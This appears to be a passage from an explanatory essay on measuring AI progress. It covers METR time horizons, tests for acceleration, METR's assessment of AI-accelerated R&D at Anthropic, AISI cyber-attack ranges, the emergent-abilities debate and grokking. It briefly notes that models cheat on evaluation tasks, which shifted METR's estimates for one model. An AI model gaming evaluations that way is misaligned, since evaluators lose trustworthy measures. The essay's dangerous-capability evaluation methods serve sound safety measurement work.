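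METR (2026) had already tried to fix this in the January version, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within two months, the results were becoming sensitive to details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. At a doubling time of four months, 20% is only about five weeks of progress, so the mistake mattered much less than the shortage of long tasks. How evaluators treat cheating can matter far more, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

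In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the suite looked exhausted only because METR used a 50% success threshold, and that a threshold of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room. This is a good reason to report the 80% horizon too. It falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous, so the estimate is more precise. But with a very high threshold such as 95%, a few broken tasks would be enough to make even a perfect model fall short.

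### METR's update of November 2026

Another critic, Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, that they were unrepresentative, and that its tasks are unrealistic. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer can mark every task, no task involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes.

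On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that partly addresses this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models on abilities relevant to AI research. It gives diagnostics for the time horizon and adds a new index, MCI, with robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds.

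Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the update. METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

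Longer tasks help with the missing upper limit, but timing people on them is so expensive that METR has to estimate how long they would take. If it overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too high but the slope of the trend wouldn't change. If it overestimated only the new, long tasks, the newest models' horizons would be inflated most and progress would seem to accelerate.

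Evaluators can compare time horizons from test suites with results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that abilities in real work grow much more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

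A rough calculation partly supports him. If METR's curve passes through the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than the recent pace on METR's own tasks. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks shorter than any in the two ranges. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rates.

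### Fitting a slope before and after a date

A simple test for a change of pace is to choose a date, fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed.

Suppose the index scores of a developer's best model in six successive quarters are 140, 143, 146, 149, 156 and 163. The score at the break counts in both the earlier and the later line. If the break is at the fourth score, the earlier line rises by 3 points a quarter and the later one by 7, so the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. If the break is at the third score, the earlier line still rises by 3 points a quarter, but the best fit to the last four scores rises by 5.8, so the ratio is about 1.9.

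| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third score | 3.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourth score | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Fifth score | 3.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |

All three results point to an acceleration, but an evaluator who tried each break and published only the largest ratio would exaggerate it. With noisier scores, the same search can find an acceleration where there is none. Evaluators should set the break before they look at the scores, perhaps at the date when a developer changed its methods, or report the ratio for every reasonable break.

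Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to past data, such as a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compares how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. A more flexible curve always fits the known scores at least as well, but it predicts new ones better only if it captures a real trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

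### Telling a step from a steeper slope

Even a large ratio does not prove a lasting change of pace. In the example, the fifth score was 156, and the old trend would have given 152. There are three possible explanations for the extra 4 points. They may be noise, in which case later scores will return to the old line. They may be a step, which raises every later score by 4 points but leaves progress as fast as before. Or the slope may have become steeper, so that each new model gains 7 points. The three explanations predict different scores for the next models:

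| Explanation | Sixth score | Seventh score | Eighth score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 155 | 158 | 161 |
| Step | 159 | 162 | 165 |
| Steeper slope | 163 | 170 | 177 |

On the slope test, a step can look like a lasting rise in speed for some time. Suppose the scores continue 156, 159, 162, 165, as they would after a step, and the evaluator keeps the break at the fourth score. The ratio is 2.3 when the fifth model appears, then falls to 1.7, 1.4 and 1.3 with the next three, even though the developer gained only its usual 3 points a quarter after the jump. With a lasting rise in speed, the ratio would stay near 2.3. Recalculating the ratio after each release, with the same break, can therefore help distinguish the two.

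How many later models the evaluator needs depends mostly on the noise. Part of it is measurement error, which the evaluator can reduce by testing the same model on more items. The rest comes from real differences between models, since some releases turn out better than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the trend, and only more models can average that out. If each score varies around the line with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of a slope through n evenly spaced scores is

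s / √(n(n² − 1) / 12).

Suppose s is 2 points. The four scores before the jump give the old slope with a standard error of 0.9. The jump and one later model give the new slope with a standard error of 2.8, which is far too large to detect a change from 3 to 7 points a quarter. The new slope's standard error falls to 1.4 with two later models and 0.9 with three. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, the 4-point difference between the slopes has to be about 2.8 times their combined standard error, which takes three later models.

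If s is 1 point, two later models are enough. If s is 4 points, four earlier scores leave the old slope too uncertain for any number of later models to be enough, but with 12 earlier scores, four later models would be. Smaller changes take longer to confirm. With s at 2 points and 12 earlier scores, the evaluator would need six later models, or a year and a half of quarterly releases, to detect a 40% rise in speed.

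### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the slope test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's range The Last Ones. The ratio depended on where Anthropic put the break, as it did in the example. Anthropic also said that cyber skills were not an explicit goal of the model's training. If so, an evaluator would not have known to expect them from a list of what the developer was trying to improve.

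Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, up from 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is nearly three doublings in about two months. METR's tests could not confirm the estimate because its chart only went up to 16 hours, where the suite was running out of tasks. Marcus pointed out that the model was not far above the trend on the broader ECI scale.

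In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the model's lead in coding. It could be a fluke, and he noted that a single data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on ECI, so it may have just caught up. An unusually large increase in training computation could also have produced a one-time jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the model before it, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase with every model. But if models were learning general skills for working independently, or if AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the trend would become steeper. Results from one model could not show which explanation was right.

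### METR's study of Anthropic

Later models arrived, but the public could not use them. METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They found that Anthropic's AECI scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

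The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. These models are important for deciding whether progress took a single step up or moved onto a steeper line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they continue along the steeper line.

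The ratio has also risen, as expected if the slope had become steeper. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's figure is 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. If there had been a step instead, the ratio should have fallen as more models arrived. But the rise is small compared with METR's interval, and three models are about the minimum for telling a step from a steeper slope, even when the noise is modest.

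Other choices in the analysis change the result more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae adds that METR thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the worked example, where the later slope is 7 points a quarter, raising the old slope from 3 to 4 would lower the ratio from 2.3 to 1.75.

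Evaluators also need to date models consistently, because a company normally has a model for some time before releasing it. If an evaluator dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer scores would appear too early and the trend line would bend upwards even if progress were steady.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In informal polls, staff with access to the newest model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

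Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and did so for a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

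METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Overall, it judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This makes a return to the old trend unlikely at Anthropic, but the result for all developers together is much less clear. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers whether the company had crossed its own early-warning threshold.

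### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI measures a model's time horizon for cyber security, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. A time horizon of one hour would grow to 2.8 hours after a year at the slower pace and 5.9 hours at the faster one.

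Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Having results from two companies is stronger evidence than having one, since an unusually good training run at Anthropic would not explain OpenAI's result. But AISI tested both models on the same suite, so overestimates of how long its longest tasks take would have raised both scores. Mythos Preview never failed those tasks, so AISI could tell that its horizon was above the trends but could not reliably estimate how far above.

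AISI's trend is steeper with a larger token budget, so switching to a larger budget halfway through a series would look like a sudden acceleration. When evaluators change the budget, the harness or the tasks, they need to rerun some of the older models under the new conditions before comparing slopes. METR did this when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, re-estimating the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available to test, which is a good reason to keep access to old models for as long as possible.

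## Checking whether the jump comes from the metric

The scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, even if an evaluator tests every model under the same conditions. An all-or-nothing metric gives credit only when the whole answer or task is correct. As models get more of each answer right, their scores stay close to zero until they can produce complete answers, and then climb quickly.

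In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric explains many reported emergent abilities. They proposed that a model's error rate on each small part of an answer falls smoothly with scale, and that researchers create the jump when they turn those errors into a score.

### How a smooth curve becomes a jump

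If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p, so p = e^(−loss). For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that an answer has L parts, such as the digits of a sum, and that the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each part right with probability p, and a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another no more likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer with ten parts:

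| Chance that each part is right | Average number of parts right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.82 |

Going from five correct parts to seven raises the all-or-nothing score by about 3 percentage points, while going from seven to nine raises it by 32. In the last row, a gain of less than one correct part raises the score by another 47 points. With longer answers, the score stays low until the model is more accurate on each part. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time would complete 59% of five-part answers but only 3% of 32-part answers.

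The researchers instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the rise in p, from 5 to 3, then 1, then 0.2 in the table.

GPT-3's three-digit sums show how much the choice of metric can matter. If every answer had three digits, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got each digit right under 22%, about 43% and about 93% of the time. So the ability would have been well developed already in the 13-billion-parameter version, which got only 8% of the sums right. The conversion is rough, because some answers have four digits and some digits are harder than others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but find that the formula still gives curves shaped like the published ones.

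Multiple-choice questions have only one part to get right, but the usual metric can still produce jumps. It gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. If the correct option goes from 30% to 34% while the most likely wrong option stays at 32%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score changes more smoothly. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

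### Why small tests report zero

Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often use too few test items to measure what small models can do. A test with n items cannot detect a success rate much below 1/n, and small models' success rates are tiny under an all-or-nothing metric.

Suppose a model fails all n attempts. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one that would produce n failures 5% of the time:

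(1 − P)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − P) = −3.0. When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so P is about 3/n. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit, which is about 6% after 50 failures, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is a little too high for very short tests, giving 30% for ten attempts when the exact figure is 26%.

A model can fail every long task in a test and still be able to do most of the parts. If it fails all 50 ten-part tasks, its true success rate on whole tasks could still be nearly 6%. The tenth root of that is about 0.75, so the model might be getting three quarters of the parts right. In the example above, the model with p = 0.7 would score zero on a 50-item test about one time in four, and the model with p = 0.5 would nearly always score zero. An evaluator who tested both could record two zeros and wrongly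 conclude that nothing had changed.

The researchers also attribute the apparent jumps to large gaps between model sizes. When they did their experiments, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Nobody could test a model between the two largest, which differ in size by a factor of 26.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested these GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When four- or five-digit answers had to match exactly, the scores showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the models improved smoothly with size. They then generated many more test items and found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

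They next surveyed existing BIG-bench results using a published "emergence score", which divides a model family's total rise by the typical change from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Task scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give an emergence score of 4, while task scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.8 give 80. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the BIG-bench cases in Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

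This is suggestive, but the 92% depends on how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks use one of these two metrics, most jumps will appear under them, whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs with a different metric is a better test, and the researchers were able to do this for Google's LaMDA models. On the tasks they chose, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score.

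Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results with networks that recognised handwritten digits or characters by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not how often that happened with language models. The researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

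### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei responds to the criticism that jumps come from the metric. He accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but gives examples of jumps that remain. On a task of converting text into the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve bent sharply at one model size. On another set of BIG-bench results, several partial-credit metrics rose steeply at the same model size as the all-or-nothing metric.

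He also describes tasks on which performance got worse over several model sizes and then improved suddenly. This is hard to reconcile with the power-of-L argument, because p^L rises whenever p does, so an exact-match metric cannot turn steady progress into a fall followed by a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues' best answer is that researchers had many places to look for jumps. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though multiplying their figures gives about 88,000. If only one combination in a thousand looked like a jump by chance, there would still be about 88 false examples. A few striking curves are therefore weak evidence of how common real jumps are. But chance does not explain why the curves for several metrics on the same task would bend at the same point, unless those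 metrics all reflect the same lucky or unlucky answers.

The two explanations can both be true. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Caballero and colleagues fit scaling curves with real breaks in them, and that Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many separate skills one at a time. A task that needs several of these skills would then become possible only when a model had learned the last of them.

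### A threshold in training loss

Much stronger evidence for real thresholds came from an experiment that did not depend on picking out unusual curves. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text for every model so that they could compare losses directly. They then plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size, using checkpoints taken about every 43 billion tokens from the three longest training runs.

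Models with equal loss did equally well, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained for less. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model's score stayed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school math problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

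Du and colleagues checked MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement involved no knowledge of the answers. For example, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time, with a score of 0, and wrong otherwise, with a score of 2, so its average is 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25%, its average falls to 0.75, even though it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only scores below 0.75 therefore show any ability to answer the questions.

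Du and colleagues raise the same point against the LaMDA result. They infer from the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on any of the four tasks shown. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect small models becoming less overconfident.

Small test size cannot explain the flat part of the curve. The MMLU test had 14,042 questions, so a score at chance had a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

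A threshold in loss also explains why an ability can seem to depend on size. Du and colleagues use the scaling law L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size would remove. An ability with a loss threshold of η then appears at a size of

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

With made-up values of L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 1 billion and α = 0.3, models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 30 billion parameters would have losses of 2.7, 2.42 and 2.06. If η is 2.2, the formula puts the threshold at about 10 billion parameters. An evaluator who tested only the first two models would find nothing, even though the loss was already falling toward 2.2.

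Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumping vertically. They used smoother metrics only on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. GSM8K problems take several steps and the researchers scored only the final answer, so the power-of-L explanation could still account for the flat start there. A loss of 2.2 has no meaning for a model trained on different text or with a different tokenizer.

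The result still shows that not every jump comes from the metric. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. That is fair for the phenomenon as a whole but not for each individual case, because rescoring can usually show whether a particular jump depends on the metric.

### Smooth curves found afterwards

A jump that disappears under partial credit may still have been unpredictable. Wei reports that he and his co-authors had seen loss improve in small models whose task scores were still at chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would begin to rise. He had seen no good evidence that anyone could. He thinks a smooth substitute metric would be very important if it made such forecasts possible. He notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with at most a thousandth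 of the computation, whereas some abilities could not be predicted even from a model with half the computation.

Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that forecasters have a better chance with a measure that changes as models improve than with one that stays at zero. They recommend smooth metrics for forecasting, and very large tests for anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing metric. But small errors in p, the probability of getting each part of a task right, become large errors in p^L, the probability of getting all L parts right. Suppose three models have p values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a ten-part task. Extending the line gives 0.8 for the next model, and a whole-task score of 11%. If the true value is 0.75, the score will be 6%, about half the forecast, and if it is 0.85, the score will be 20%, nearly double the forecast. Multiple-choice scores are even harder to predict, because they also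 depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

An evaluator who looks for a smooth curve after a jump can try several metrics and keep the one that gives the straightest line, which a forecaster cannot do. To show that the metric is useful for warning of jumps, the evaluator would have to choose it first and then use it to predict the performance of a model that nobody has tested.

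### When only the whole task counts

Jumps may still matter even if the mirage argument is right about where they come from. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei argues that giving 37 partial credit for being close tells us little about whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding the credit would be arbitrary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares the mirage argument with Du and colleagues' results and reaches a related conclusion, that the question involves both the mathematical form of a metric and what a given score means for mastery of the task.

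The same is true of many attacks. A criminal who wants to encrypt a company's files gets nothing from a model that finds a way in but never gains control of the machines. A laboratory protocol that leaves out one essential component may be useless. For harms like these, a sudden rise in complete successes makes the model suddenly more dangerous, even if its skill at each step had been growing steadily for years.

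Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from the model, and they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds. Their argument is still useful in practice, because a high partial score gives the developer a reason to prepare before anyone sees a complete success.

Partial scores also have a weakness, because a model may do every part well and still fail to combine them. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly succeed at single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes.

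In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, but its average success rate on whole scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are not directly comparable, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it every time. Some of the gap could therefore come from unreliability on individual parts of a scenario, as the power of L predicts, and some from difficulty keeping a long plan coherent.

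### The 32-step network range

We can apply both kinds of scoring to a recent jump on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In April 2026 AISI reported ten runs each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the average number of steps, as explained below.

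| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that completed all 32 steps | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Success rate per step that would give this average | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Completed runs that this rate predicts | 22% | 46% |

The new model was the first to complete the whole attack, so counting only complete runs makes the ability seem to appear in a single release. The average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%, which is a substantial improvement on a model that could already do half the attack.

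With only ten runs per model, the April completion counts also don't establish on their own that the completion rate had risen. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs, but its true completion rate could have been as high as 26%. If the two models had been equally good, the completed runs would have split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

We can ask how much of the difference the power of L would produce. Suppose the model has to do the steps in order, succeeds at each with probability p, and stops at its first failure. The expected number of steps is then

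p + p² + p³ + … + p³².

An average of 16 steps requires p to be about 0.953, and an average of 22 requires about 0.976, so the failure rate per step falls by half, from 4.7% to 2.4%. Raising p to the power 32 gives completion rates of 22% and 46%. A modest gain in reliability, equal at every step, would therefore raise completions by 24 percentage points, compared with the 30 that AISI observed. A model with a 22% completion rate has about a one in eleven chance of finishing none of its ten runs, so the calculation doesn't rule out Opus 4.6 finishing none.

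But the steps are probably not equally hard. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps, 96 of them in its three full runs, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, its unsuccessful runs should have averaged 13 or 14 steps, and those of Opus 4.6 about 12 rather than the actual 16. Both models got further than expected before they stopped, which suggests that the hard steps come mostly late in the attack. If completion depends on a handful of hard steps, the relevant L is much smaller than 32, and the metric exaggerates the improvement less. The improvement would then be mainly in the model's ability to do those steps.

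AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports another uneven pattern. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for one step or could not sustain a long plan.

The token limit may have stopped some runs too. A later analysis in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that only the oldest and newest of five models had levelled off on the range by 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6, one of the other three, was still making progress, so its score of zero complete runs might not hold with a larger budget.

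More runs followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten runs. In May, AISI reported three completions in ten runs for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. We can't learn anything about GPT-5.5 from a difference of one run. The gap between Mythos Preview's six completions and Opus 4.6's zero is much harder to attribute to luck, since two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about once in 90 comparisons.

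The rise from three to six between the two Mythos checkpoints could easily be chance. However, the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, without any new release.

All-or-nothing scoring and the small number of runs therefore explain why The Last Ones seemed to become solvable so suddenly. They do not explain the average gain of six steps, which also appears under partial credit, or the six completions in ten attempts a month later. AISI would have to publish the success rate at each step to show whether the extra steps came from a general gain in reliability or from getting past a few steps that had stopped every earlier model.

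### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who sees a jump can check it in four stages. The first uses results that already exist, so it costs almost nothing.

1. Rescore the recorded answers with partial credit. For a sum this could be the share of correct digits, for a long task the number of steps, and for a multiple-choice test the probability of the correct option. Use more than one partial metric, because each involves arbitrary choices, and work out what guessing would score on each. If the partial score rises steadily through the models, the original metric has exaggerated the jump. If it leaps at the same model, the metric is not the cause.

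2. Add trials for every model that scored zero or close to it, including the older ones. To be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failures without a success. That is affordable for short questions but not for a 20-hour cyber range, where counting steps is the more practical way to get information from each run. If money is short, AISI's optstop tool can help decide where to add them.

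3. Plot the scores against loss instead of parameter count or release date. If models of several sizes share one curve with a bend in it, the ability probably has a real threshold. The developer has to measure every model's loss on the same text, and should train from more than one seed where it can, since runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with different abilities. Outsiders rarely have these figures and may have to use a capability index. Pre-training loss is also a poor guide to models that differ mainly in their post-training.

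4. State which metric matches the harm in question, and why. If the attacker needs control of the whole network, the complete runs matter most, and the average number of steps is an early warning. If an intruder could steal valuable data halfway through, evaluators should report how often the model reaches that point. The number of attempts also belongs in the metric. At Mythos Preview's original rate of three completions in ten, an attacker who could try ten times against the same undefended network would have about a 97% chance of taking it over at least once.

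## Checking whether something changed inside the model

Rescoring can show that a jump in a model's score does not come from the metric, but it can't show what caused the jump. To find the cause, researchers have to look at how the model works out its answers. If the model has gone through a real transition, its internal computation should change at about the same time as its behaviour.

Timing alone is weak evidence because many things change inside a network during training, so researchers also interfere with the network. In ablation, they disable one part and see whether the ability disappears. In patching, they copy a part's activity from a model that has the ability into one that lacks it, and see whether the ability appears. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out an identifiable calculation. The two best-known examples come from small networks studied in 2022 and 2023.

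### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol. In one run, a network trained on half of a division table got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, held out for testing, it showed almost no progress for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get those examples right too. The researchers called this delayed improvement "grokking".

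Test scores lagged behind training scores mostly when training data were barely sufficient. With more data, the two rose together. On a task about combining permutations, when the network saw 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gave correct answers for those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it could add the others as well.

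The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. If k is 1, for example, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, and 37 is the right answer. The network gives each possible answer c a score based on

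cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are easy to confuse. The network avoids this by adding up the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

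Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run and measured the loss in two ways. They measured it with only the five frequencies left in, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself, and with those five taken out, which shows how well the network does without that method. Both measures changed smoothly, long before the test score jumped. The researchers concluded that the network first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, caused the last stage. The test score jumped only during that stage.

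*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains why the circuit had so little effect until then. On pairs that weren't in the training data, the memorised solution still affects the output, but it only adds noise to the general solution. A network can therefore contain a nearly complete circuit and still fail almost every test item.

Weight decay may not explain every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty, but Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal by Thilak and colleagues that the training algorithm can sometimes have a similar effect by itself.

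A late jump in test scores does not prove that a new circuit has formed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no layers for a circuit to form in. The evidence for a circuit in modular addition comes from the ablations and the formula, not the shape of the learning curve. The researchers also needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies, so they could not have used these measures to predict the jump.

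### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that lets a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Attention heads are components that bring information from some earlier tokens to the current one.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Marta Quill", and the model has just read "Marta" again. The model needs two heads to predict "Quill":

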